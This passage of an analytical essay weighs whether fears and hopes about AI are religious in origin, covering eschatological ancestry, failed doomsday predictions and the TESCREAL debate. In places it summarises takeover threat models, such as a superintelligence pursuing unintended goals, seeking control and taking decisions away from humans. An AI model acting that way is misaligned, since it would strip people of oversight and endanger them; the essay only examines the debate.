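Functional definitions complicate this. Two researchers might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. One works on AI safety during office hours and worries more about the mortgage. The other has stopped saving for a pension, has decided against having children and no longer sees friends who find the subject tiresome. Under Tillich's definition, only the second could count as religious, though both hold the same view of AI. He defines religion as a way of being committed to something, and people can be committed in that way to a true belief or a false one. The second researcher may also be reasonable,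 since someone whose doctor gave them the same odds of dying soon might rearrange their life too.

### Which definitions make the charge true

The third premise is about a view, so it fails under any definition that depends on how people live with the view. Critics could instead make the premise about people, by claiming that many doomers and boosters treat AI as their ultimate concern. Under Tillich's definition, that is probably true of some of them, but it is equally true of devoted nationalists, climate activists and many critics of the AI industry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that when a scholar defines religion by such functions and then finds it everywhere, this is "not a discovery but a product of one's definition".

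Definitions based on content are narrower and exclude nearly everyone. Way of the Future meets the broader ones, and perhaps Verdon's philosophy does too, but ordinary doomers and boosters do not. Under a family-resemblance definition, the result depends on the group. A circle of friends who share a canon of essays, meet every week and drop anyone who doubts that the end is near would score well above a lone researcher with the same forecast.

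If an author chooses a definition of religion for a purpose, readers can't prove it false, but they can ask whether it serves that purpose. Critics of doomers and boosters mostly want to show that these people can't be trusted to weigh evidence about AI. The label "religious" doesn't help much with that, because it covers both football supporters, who may know that their team is bad, and believers who explain away every failed prophecy. The separate features of religion are more useful. For example, a critic who suspects that an AI company has become like a church can check how it treats an employee who says the danger, or the promise, now looks much smaller than it did last year.

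## The religious ancestry of these ideas and what it proves

Many critics of AI doomers and boosters trace the expectation of superintelligence to Jewish and Christian eschatology, the part of doctrine that deals with the end of history and what follows it. Some of that ancestry is real, but it proves less than the critics tend to assume. A researcher whose view of AI has none of the features of a religion may still use ideas that began in one, just as people who say "goodbye" rarely mean "God be with you", the phrase it comes from.

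### New bodies in a new world

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the best-known case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), an article he expanded into a book two years later. He compared popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found writers who feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect human beings to change so that they can live there in purified bodies.

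Geraci's main modern examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. For them, the flaw in the present world is the human body, which limits the mind and eventually dies. They hope to copy people's minds into machines, where people would think better and live in a virtual world alongside intelligent machines. Nobody would have to die, because a copied mind can be copied again. Ancient believers relied on God to bring about the new world, while Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies, quotes Geraci's summary: "Even without God, evolution guarantees the coming of the Kingdom."

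Moravec warned that an entity that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may happen routinely to humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". The sociologist James Hughes quotes this warning in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and compares it to damnation for late adopters. Kurzweil has joked about the resemblance to religion by printing a picture of himself as a street prophet with a sign, but Hughes reports that most people who expect the Singularity angrily reject the comparison.

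The parallel is close but covers only a small group of boosters. Most of Amodei's hopes, such as a tenfold increase in the pace of biological discovery, would leave people in the bodies they already have. Geraci also describes these beliefs without judging whether they are true.

### Perfection as an ending

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, looks for an older and more specific inheritance. His 2024 essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* traces the belief that intelligence will one day perfect itself and eliminate humankind in the process.

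He starts with the Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, which is closely related to *telos*, "end", and to a word for dying. Terms for spiritual perfection in Sanskrit and Arabic also suggest extinction. The Neoplatonists, philosophers of late antiquity, built a doctrine on this overlap. They taught that everything comes from a single perfect unity, and that people exist as individuals only because they have limits that this unity lacks. Anyone who became perfect would therefore lose what made them an individual.

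Christian theologians applied the doctrine to history as a whole, so history now had a goal and would end when it reached that goal. According to the Bible, Christ became perfect by dying on the cross, and Augustine taught that the deserving find perfection only in death.

This raised the question of whether to hurry. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection", while later mystics such as Meister Eckhart looked forward to reaching that limit. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a radical medieval movement that Moynihan calls "the spiritual accelerationists of their day", tried to reach it in their own lives. They reasoned that an all-powerful God is above moral rules, so people who want to become divine should abandon them too.

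Other medieval thinkers were frightened by the same idea of God. Scholastic philosophers had described a rational universe in which everything has a reason to be as it is. Islamic and Christian critics, including William of Ockham, objected that this left God no freedom to create anything else. They distinguished what God does, given the natural and moral order he has chosen, from everything he could do. Moynihan compares this to the difference between an aligned superintelligence, which respects human interests, and an unaligned one.

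The most recent ancestor Moynihan identifies is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest. Teilhard saw the cosmos as rising unstoppably towards more complex intelligence, and thought that technological civilisation was building a kind of planetary brain. He knew that the Earth would one day be cold and dead, but believed that intelligence could survive by leaving human flesh behind, which would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan finds the same scheme among today's accelerationists, though they describe it in terms of thermodynamics rather than the spirit.

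The link to Teilhard is fairly well supported, because some writers on the Singularity acknowledge it. Hughes mentions the futurist John Smart, who often compares his predictions with Teilhard's, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega" for the Singularity.

The medieval links are weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people because it would have other aims and compete for the same resources. Their argument doesn't require a perfect machine, only one good enough to win. The medieval theologians also trusted God to keep to the order he had chosen, whereas engineers have no such assurance about a machine. People can divide over whether to welcome or dread a great change without any religious inheritance, as they did within months of the start of the French Revolution.

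### Resemblance and descent

Two ideas can look alike without one coming from the other. Hughes points out that people in many cultures have expected the present world to be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, a belief known as millenarianism. Chinese peasants rebelled in the name of Maitreya, the Buddha of the future, whose scriptures promise public trees that grant wishes and an average age at marriage of 500. If peoples in different parts of the world developed similar hopes, a likeness between Kurzweil and the Book of Revelation may come from something common to all people rather than from Christianity in particular.

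Batsheva Labowe-Stoll nevertheless claims "a provable historical genealogy" for AI. Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, begins with George Boole, the Victorian mathematician whose algebra of ones and zeros underlies digital computing. Boole had a mystical experience at seventeen and later considered his mathematics a divine calling. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, compared thinking machines to the golem, the clay creature of Jewish legend, and called one of his books *God and Golem, Inc.*

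These examples show that some pioneers thought about their work in religious terms, but other examples on her list show much less. She writes that Alan Turing "did not reject" the theological objection to thinking machines, which holds that only an immortal soul can think. But Turing wrote that he was "unable to accept any part of this", and replied in theological terms only for the sake of argument. She also cites a short story by Herbert Simon, an atheist and AI pioneer, because it draws on the Garden of Eden. By that standard, almost all Western novelists would have a religious genealogy.

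The timing of popular fears also counts against the idea that they were simply inherited from Christianity. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor looks for when large numbers of people first expected technology to destroy civilisation. If Christian expectations had simply been transferred to machines, the fear should have appeared early in the Industrial Revolution, when Europe was still largely devout. He finds no such fear in the 1770s or even the 1860s, when trains and factories were changing daily life. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear became common only after 1918, when industrial weapons had killed people on a scale nobody alive had seen. This suggests that people needed a reason to fear technology, even though they already knew stories about the end of the world.

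### Löwith, Blumenberg and the idea of progress

Philosophers had already argued over a similar ancestry for the idea of progress. As Moynihan tells it, Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in disguise. Modern thinkers still expected history to lead to a fulfilment, but no longer expected God to provide it. Löwith thought this made the idea illegitimate, because thinkers who claimed to have broken with religious dogma had taken their central idea from religion without admitting it.

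Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that belief in progress arose because the apocalypse never came. As long as Christians thought God directed all of history, they had little reason to see it as their own work. But in his account, as the centuries passed and knowledge and inventions accumulated, people reasonably began to feel that they were making history themselves.

Christianity had taught Europeans to expect answers to large questions, such as what history is for and how it will end. When people later stopped trusting the Christian answers, they still wanted answers, and they looked to the idea of progress for them. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea takes over the position an old one has left empty. He blamed the excesses of progress mainly on the expectations that Christianity had created and could not meet.

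Moynihan illustrates this with the atheist philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote with great sorrow about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan thinks people can feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still expects it.

Blumenberg's account is more useful than Löwith's for judging claims about AI because it lets a reader consider each claim separately. Doctors in any culture could ask whether AI will speed up medical research. The hope that an aligned superintelligence would end all serious disagreement and bring history to its best possible state is much closer to theology. Moynihan detects this hope among some people who worry about AI risk. He objects that history will continue for as long as anyone can reason, because reasoning includes correcting one's own values.

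### Apocalypse and extinction

The word "apocalypse" covers two very different expectations, which Moynihan separated in a 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction. In a religious apocalypse, God completes the moral order of the universe by punishing the wicked and rewarding the good. Extinction ends that order, because the only beings known to care about right and wrong disappear while the rest of the universe continues. Moynihan considers extinction a modern idea, since it requires people to imagine a universe that isn't governed by their values.

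| | Religious apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes it | God | Evolution and technology | A machine with the wrong aims |
| What happens to people | The saved live on in new bodies | Some people's minds move into machines | Everyone dies |
| What happens to justice | God settles every account | Early adopters do best | Nobody is left to want it |

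The table shows why the religious ancestry is easier to see in the boosters' hopes than in the doomers' fears. Ruby Thelot (2026) combines these hopes and fears in *The AI Apocalypse*. He divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. He then fits AI to these stages, with the technologist as rescuer and a digital paradise as the utopia.

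Thelot writes that in both Christian and AI stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". This is wrong about doomers, who campaign to prevent the cataclysm and do not expect anything good to come of it. His stages are also broad enough to fit events that had nothing to do with religion. The history of the ozone layer, for example, has a prophecy, a threat and a rescue. In the 1970s chemists correctly warned that common refrigerants could destroy the layer, in the 1980s other scientists found a hole in it over Antarctica, and governments then agreed to phase the chemicals out.

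Moynihan thinks religion has had some influence on fears of extinction. He says people who ask what will ultimately happen to all value in the universe are easily tempted to give theological answers, and he suspects he did so in his own book. He also compares some people's hope of filling the universe with conscious minds to an older belief that God had already filled it with life because a full universe is the best kind.

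### The argument from origin

Critics seldom spell out how a religious origin is supposed to discredit a belief about AI. The simplest version of the argument runs:

1. The expectation that AI will transform or destroy the world descends from religious prophecies.
2. Those prophecies were false.
3. A belief that descends from a false belief is also false.
4. So the expectation about AI is false.

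The third step is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Around 1930, Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. That resemblance stopped mattering in the 1960s, when astronomers detected radiation left over from the hot early universe.

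Labowe-Stoll comes close to this fallacy. She concludes from the religious hopes of AI's pioneers that its benefits "were never the animating force behind it", and she treats the whole field as suspect. But the pioneers' motives do not determine whether an AI system helps a patient today, just as Boole's faith does not determine whether his algebra works for people who don't share it.

A more careful critic could claim only that a religious origin, like projection, removes a reason to trust the believer. To use this argument against doomers, the critic would have to show that they believe in the catastrophe because of an inherited story rather than the reasons they give. Those reasons are public, and anyone can examine each step in the argument from AI capability to catastrophe without knowing who first thought of it. The religious ancestry is informative only where a step is weak and people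 accept it anyway, because an old story may then explain their confidence.

### The record of failed doomsdays

A second argument relies on how such predictions have turned out, not on where they came from:

1. For about two thousand years, people have predicted that the world will soon end or change completely.
2. Every such prediction whose date has passed has failed.
3. The warnings about superintelligence are predictions of the same kind.
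4. So they deserve little belief.

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions and concludes that the warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) similarly suggests to effective altruists that their belief that superintelligence will arrive soon is about as likely to be wrong as religious claims of the same kind.

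This argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because a long record of failure is evidence. Laplace's rule of succession gives an idea of how much. After *n* failed predictions and no successful ones, it puts the chance that the next one comes true at 1/(*n* + 2). For 200 failures, this is 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent. A government would hardly ignore even that chance of human extinction. But the rule assumes that all the predictions are alike, so the third premise needs its own defence.

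#### Nobody records a correct forecast of extinction

One common reply is that if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Any list that people read will therefore contain only failures, whether such forecasts are usually foolish or occasionally sound. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* opens with this difficulty, though it casts doubt on predictions of an AI apocalypse.

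The reply is weaker than it looks. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after all fifty marksmen in a firing squad have fired. The prisoner could correctly say that he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to think they meant to miss. Likewise, our survival is some evidence that the earlier prophets were wrong. The reply also doesn't cover lesser disasters, such as famine or the collapse of civilisation, which would leave survivors to record that the forecast had come true.

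However, failed predictions of the end of the world are better evidence about the people who make them than about AI, since they show that people often predict doom when no such danger exists. Suppose that people would predict doom nine times in ten if AI were going to destroy humanity, and eight times in ten if it were not. By Bayes' rule, their predictions would multiply the odds of disaster by only 9/8, so an estimate of 10 per cent would rise to about 11. The mere fact that someone predicts doom should therefore hardly change our estimate in either direction, and we should base it on the evidence they offer instead.

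#### Which predictions are alike

The answer also depends on which earlier predictions are comparable. In the discussion below *The AI messiah*, Briggs says the relevant claims are that a godlike creature is coming, that those who prepare properly will enjoy heaven on earth, and that everyone will perish if they do not. Another participant instead compares AI predictions to the warnings a physicist could have given in 1942 about atomic weapons, or a doctor in January 2020 about a new disease that might kill millions. In the participant's third example, an Aztec ruler in 1519 dismisses reports of strangers in giant boats because his priests have so often been wrong about the sun failing to rise, and he soon loses his empire.

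These examples were easy to choose in hindsight, and history also contains many false alarms about weapons, diseases and invaders. But they show that the failures of religious prophets are a poor guide to warnings from people with better evidence.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* tries to settle the matter by comparing AI researchers with climate scientists. It cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly predicted warming, and ten also matched the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, had repeatedly overpromised. A 1973 British report recorded widespread disappointment with the field, and Japan's "Fifth Generation" project ended in 1992 after spending $850 million.

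This is a fair test of a field's reliability, but the examples are old. Readers of the essay replied that AI has more recently beaten many forecasts, for example by defeating a Go champion in 2016. One who had worked on climate for almost ten years added that climate and AI were in much the same position, since many of the intermediate predictions in both fields had come true but the catastrophes some people feared had not yet happened. Better forecasts of AI's progress are still stronger evidence about its abilities than about whether anyone will lose control of it.

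#### Bombers, famine and the millennium bug

Landau-Taylor compares AI with a century of warnings about technology, many of which came from scientists and statesmen rather than prophets. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. That war killed around 7 per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation within a decade. Others expected pollution or the exhaustion of raw materials to bring down industrial society.

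Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a common pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and usually reason well within their stated assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how this could happen soon, with looser arguments but plenty of caveats. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though usually nobody has refuted the original argument.

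Some of these disasters may have failed to arrive because people acted on the warnings, so a failed prediction doesn't prove that the warning was foolish. Landau-Taylor himself notes that rich countries required factories to clean up their waste in the 1970s. Hughes describes the "millennium bug", a fault in old software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and 1 January 2000 passed without major problems. Analysts still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary, but many believe it prevented serious failures.

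A danger can be real even if the disaster never happens. Hughes, for example, considers people's terror during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 "entirely warranted".

Despite his examples, Landau-Taylor concludes that people should judge each prediction of disaster on its technical merits. He mainly objects that AI doomers move from claiming a catastrophe is possible to claiming it is coming soon. He mentions a 2020 forecast that deliberately assumed a "relatively unrealistic" path to advanced AI because it was easier to analyse, and he thinks that behind such calculations is just experts' feeling that the end is near. That suspicion was reasonable when forecasters had little to measure, but it is less convincing in late 2026, when forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland change their dates in response to tests of new models.

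A person's own record of predictions may be more informative than the record of doomsayers in general. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects past predictions by Yudkowsky that its author considers dramatic and overconfident. The author admits to choosing the examples selectively, so they aren't a fair measure of Yudkowsky's overall record. But they still give readers a reason to examine Yudkowsky's arguments rather than take his estimates on trust.

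### Checking for inherited distortions

Hughes thinks millenarian reactions are unavoidable when people think about catastrophe or utopia. He doesn't regard them all as bad, since they can push slow institutions to act. He recommends watching for four errors: being too hopeful about the outcome, being too gloomy about it, deciding that nothing anyone does will matter, and believing that a particular person or group has a unique mission to save the world.

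Each of these attitudes can also be correct. Humanity would be helpless against certain cosmic explosions, and some individuals do change history. So when Hughes finds one of these attitudes in a forecast, he advises looking for alternatives the forecaster may have missed because of it, rather than treating it as a refutation.

Erring toward gloom can also do harm. In 2005 Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist much more afraid of new technology than Kurzweil was, jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. They feared that terrorists would use it as a recipe. By the following year, American government scientists had used the genome to develop an experimental vaccine. This doesn't prove that publication was safe, but anyone thinking only of the worst case could easily have overlooked that benefit.

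The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom Hughes cites, noticed that most predictions of digital immortality fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime. If wishful thinking explains this, older forecasters should tend to predict earlier dates than younger ones with the same evidence. A survey could test this.

Another habit is to consider only paradise and extinction. One reader of *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* suggests that people like this choice because it relieves them of uncertainty. People who tell the story of the Singularity now mostly leave out Vinge's other possible future, in which no machine ever wakes up. A commenter on *The AI messiah* suspects that the familiar story of a single saviour or destroyer also makes people overlook slower scenarios, in which many AI systems gradually take over the economy and people matter less and less to it.

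The expectation of a final, irreversible moment needs particular scrutiny because doomers usually argue less for the permanence of human defeat than for the defeat itself. Believers in a Last Judgment do not have to explain why it is the last, but anyone who forecasts permanent defeat has to explain why it would be permanent. Readers who grew up with stories about the end of the world may forget to ask for that explanation.

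## Whether doomers and boosters believe the same thing

The critics' fourth premise is that doomers and boosters expect much the same things from AI. On this view, the camps agree about what matters, and one side dreads what the other welcomes. Their ideas could have a common origin without this being true, just as two sisters can grow up in the same church and disagree about whether God exists.

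Calling doomers and boosters mirror images can mean that they make the same predictions, argue in the same way, or come from the same small social world. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true without the others. The shared social world is fairly well documented. Both camps predict that AI will become very powerful, but they agree on few other predictions.

### Doctorow, White and the shared belief

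In *The real AI fight*, published in Pluralistic the week after Altman's return to OpenAI, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow argued that the two sides make the same prediction. He writes that doomers believe large language models could one day "wake up" and annihilate or enslave humanity, and that accelerationists believe the models have the same potential but want faster development anyway. To people who don't expect consciousness to arise from applied statistics, he argues, the two sides look nearly identical because they share this "extremely weird belief". Doctorow compares it to thinking that if we keep breeding faster horses, we'll eventually get a locomotive.

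He was building on Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, in which Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, observes that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume a super-powerful AGI is "just around the corner". *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* makes the same comparison in religious terms, describing a "sectarian disagreement" among people who all expect language models to achieve "god-like powers".

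An outsider who doesn't believe AI will become a superior being can reasonably see doomers and boosters as believing the same thing. To that person, their shared belief matters more than their dispute over whether such a being would be friendly. Doctorow accepts that people might one day build something that thinks, and he admires a human rights group that used a language model to pull details from the files of wrongful convictions. But he rejects the certainty that language models will turn into a superior being.

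But Doctorow gets the supposedly shared belief wrong. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a conscious machine, only one that is very good at steering events. And leading accelerationists deny that AI could annihilate humanity, or put the chance at about zero, so they don't hold the belief he attributes to both sides. His comparison with horses is also less convincing now. Since 2023 language models have done original mathematics, which suggests that developing them further can change what they can do, though it doesn't show that one will ever want anything.

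### Same hopes, different odds

Andreessen and Yudkowsky would both like people to live longer and settle other worlds, but they disagree about what AI will do. That is closer to the reverse of mirror images, which, strictly speaking, would predict the same thing and want opposite things.

Two people can value every outcome identically and still disagree about whether to build AI because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose both count a good outcome as a gain of 1, a catastrophe as a loss of 9, and doing nothing as 0. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building AI is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent should therefore build, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent should refuse. Evidence about the risk could bring these two together, but it couldn't do much to reconcile people who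 wanted opposite things.

A few accelerationists come close to being mirror images of the doomers. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* quotes an early e/acc website whose writers declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". People who expect machines to replace humans and are pleased about it share the doomers' forecast but feel the opposite way about it.

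Verdon puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at or near zero. But according to Truthdig, the risk he wants to minimise is to "life itself, as a whole", and he thinks future life may be entirely technological. He might not call it a catastrophe if machines replaced humanity and went on thinking. In that case, he and Yudkowsky would be estimating the risk of different events, and they might disagree less about what will happen than their estimates suggest.

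### Seven people on four questions

The table compares seven prominent people. Most entries come from their own books, essays and interviews, but Verdon's come from Torres's quotations of him. The statements span two decades. Kurzweil's are from *The Singularity Is Near*, and Altman's view of the danger is from a 2015 blog post. Hinton gave his odds to BBC radio in December 2024, and Amodei gave his at a public event in September 2025.

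| Person | How powerful AI will be | Whether it will have its own goals | Chance of catastrophe | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Far beyond people at every mental task | Yes, and not the ones its makers intended | Near certain with current methods | Stop, under an international treaty |
| Hinton | Smarter than people | Yes, probably including a drive for control | 10–20% within three decades | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe |
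| Amodei | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Perhaps, as an accident of training | 25% that things go very badly | Build it carefully, with legal safeguards |
| Altman | Superhuman, at some abilities before others | Possibly, with indifference to people | No figure, but probably the greatest threat to humanity | Build it, with some regulation |
| Kurzweil | A billion times today's human intelligence by 2045 | Shared with people, who will merge with it | Real but manageable | Merge with it and develop defences |
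| Verdon | Enough to help spread civilisation across galaxies | Future life may be entirely technological | Zero or near zero | Build it as fast as possible |
| Andreessen | Probably more important than electricity | No | None, since the fear is a "category error" | Build it as fast as possible |

Doctorow and White are right that all seven expect AI to be extremely powerful. But the next two columns also contain predictions. Whether a machine will have aims its makers didn't choose depends on how training works, not on how optimistic people are, and researchers can run experiments on it.

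The seven don't form two groups, either. Amodei gives slightly worse odds than Hinton, though his estimate includes very bad outcomes short of extinction. Yet Hinton has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, while Amodei runs a company that tries to stay at the front of the field. They differ partly over a further prediction. Amodei has long argued that other firms will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, so it is safer for careful companies to keep up with them. Someone could accept Hinton's odds and still agree with Amodei on this, or accept Amodei's odds and agree with Hinton.

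### Andreessen's tutor and toaster

Andreessen's row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a shared belief. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published four months before his manifesto, Andreessen describes AI as "a computer program like any other" that people own and control. He calls the idea that it will develop a mind of its own and decide to kill us a "superstitious handwave". He writes that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

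So Andreessen denies that AI will be the superior being that Doctorow and White say both camps believe in. But in the same essay he promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful" and that stays beside the child with "the machine version of infinite love". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, calls this a "bait-and-switch con". In Jacobs's reading, Andreessen treats AI as mere code when the question is whether it could be dangerous, but gives it virtues when he describes its benefits. Jacobs predicts that Andreessen won't explain how a machine can be perfectly virtuous but never vicious, and Andreessen doesn't explain it in his discussion of killer AI.

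Some of Andreessen's description of AI tutors is only loose language. A recorded bedtime story is also infinitely patient, and nobody thinks it has feelings. But a tutor that adapts to a child for years, and helps the child do as well as possible, has to work towards an end. Software can do that without being alive, as the chess program Stockfish does when it works towards checkmate. By arguing that AI isn't alive, Andreessen therefore answers a claim that Yudkowsky doesn't make. He has very little basis for his confidence that AI will never pursue anything its owners didn't want, but he does believe it, and Yudkowsky believes the opposite.

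Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist movement, thinks the gap is wider still, and told Religion News Service that it "seems like an important disagreement". Brennan said Andreessen expects AI "to be transformative the same way the internet was", while many safety advocates think it could either kill everyone or turn the asteroid belt into a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, where people would live forever without material scarcity.

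This understates what Andreessen expects, which is far more than the internet has done. In the June essay he ranks AI with electricity and microchips, "and probably beyond those", and thinks it could help people cure all diseases and travel between the stars. Shin (2023), reporting on the essay for Fortune, highlighted its promise of a "material utopia". In his later manifesto, Andreessen looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff" and a population of 50 billion or more.

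He doesn't predict a change in who is in charge. He writes in the manifesto that people "will always be the masters of technology", whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to take decisions away from humans. Brennan is right that the two men disagree about something important, but the size of the change is a poor way to describe their disagreement.

### TESCREAL and the family quarrel

Torres thinks the camps resemble each other because they are related. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. They are transhumanism; extropianism, a libertarian version of it from the 1990s; singularitarianism, whose followers want to help bring about the Singularity; cosmism, which looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space; rationalism; effective altruism; and longtermism, the view that influencing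 the far future for the better is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL bundle drives the race to build AGI. On the page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* at DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the bundle's values to Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presents utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. Torres describes the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as a "clash of eschatologies" within one secular religion. Torres grew up evangelical, became a transhumanist and now uses the phrase "ardent apostate".

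Much of the shared history of doomers and boosters is well documented. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Torres recalls the Extropians' mailing list, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky exchanged ideas with Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who hopes that people will merge with technology. The list therefore helped to form both Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, and Goertzel, a leading enthusiast. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, also echoes the Extropians. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to found OpenAI.

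The two camps' hopes also overlap. In Truthdig, Torres points out that longtermists want to maximise whatever makes the universe morally valuable, such as happy experience, while Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible. A galaxy of unconscious machines might satisfy Verdon's goal but not the longtermists', since it could use a great deal of energy and contain no happiness. But Verdon also considers the loss of consciousness the worst possible outcome, and both programmes lead to a huge civilisation spread across space. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except human-level AI.

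Shear's remark supports what Torres says about temperament and origins, but it is evidence against the claim that the camps differ only in attitude, because someone who welcomes every technology except AI must believe something about AI that they don't believe about the others.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants a good deal of this. Behind the argument between Yudkowsky and Andreessen, Brennan finds several common assumptions: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice first that both believe in voting. (If Andreessen does expect the future to become very strange very soon, Brennan's later comparison with the internet undersells him.)

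Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. Someone who accepts one of the ideologies in the acronym doesn't necessarily accept the other six. An effective altruist, for instance, may worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objects more sharply, telling Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands in the history of AI that don't fit. He also accused Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them, and he thinks this is why few scholars have engaged seriously with the idea. Torres replied that the concept is fairly new and spreading, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement Torres considers dangerous and often racist.

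The argument's tone has no bearing on whether it's true, but the history it leaves out does. Hinton spent decades as an academic working on neural networks before he became alarmed, and Andreessen made his name with the web browser Netscape. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, suggests that accelerationism also spread so quickly among technologists because it answered the public's growing distrust of the whole technology industry. An engineer tired of hearing that his work harmed society could take up the slogan without having read about the Singularity. So the TESCREAL account works better as a history of the people who started the debate than as a description of everyone who has since joined it.

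### Yudkowsky before and after

Yudkowsky's career is the strongest evidence that the camps have a common origin. In 2000 he wrote that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. The mission of the institute he founded that year was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". Torres remarks in Truthdig that accelerationists now want the same thing. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

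The young Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what was right and do it, so the fastest route to a good future was to build one. He later concluded that a mind can be brilliant at pursuing any goal, including one that leaves no room for people, and he came to see rushing to build one as dangerous.

Yudkowsky's hopes seem to have changed much less. He would still welcome a superintelligence with the right aims, if anyone knew how to make one, and Brennan calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. Torres disputes this, arguing that replacing humans with posthumans would still end our species. Brennan thinks an upload with their memories and personality would still be Brennan, and Torres doesn't. The two disagree about what it takes for a person to survive, and a reader who sides with Torres may count Yudkowsky's best case as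 a kind of extinction too.

This history suggests that the camps differ in more than mood. Yudkowsky's background, friends and most of his hopes stayed the same, but he replaced one premise and reached the opposite conclusion about what to do. If his new premise about goals is wrong, the policy he favored when he was younger was better. Altman became interested in AGI partly because of Yudkowsky and set out to build it.

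### Arguing from enormous stakes

Doomers and boosters may reason alike even where they disagree. Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) describes both as dealing in "stories of doom and glory". White charges that either philosophy can justify almost any course of action its followers want to take. Epstein, the humanist chaplain, similarly told Religion News Service that the camps are like denominations so sure of their view of AI that they think it "justifies almost anything".

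Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. An action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives on average. Or suppose that AI would prevent a million deaths a year. Anyone who delays it by a year is then responsible for a million deaths, which is how Andreessen comes to call such delay "a form of murder". Both calculations depend on numbers that nobody has measured, and both produce totals so large that they outweigh every other consideration.

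Torres has found an older version on the boosters' side. Under the precautionary principle, people should avoid actions that might do serious harm. The Extropians opposed it with a "proactionary" principle, under which people should count the harm of not acting. As styles of argument, the two are nearly mirror images.

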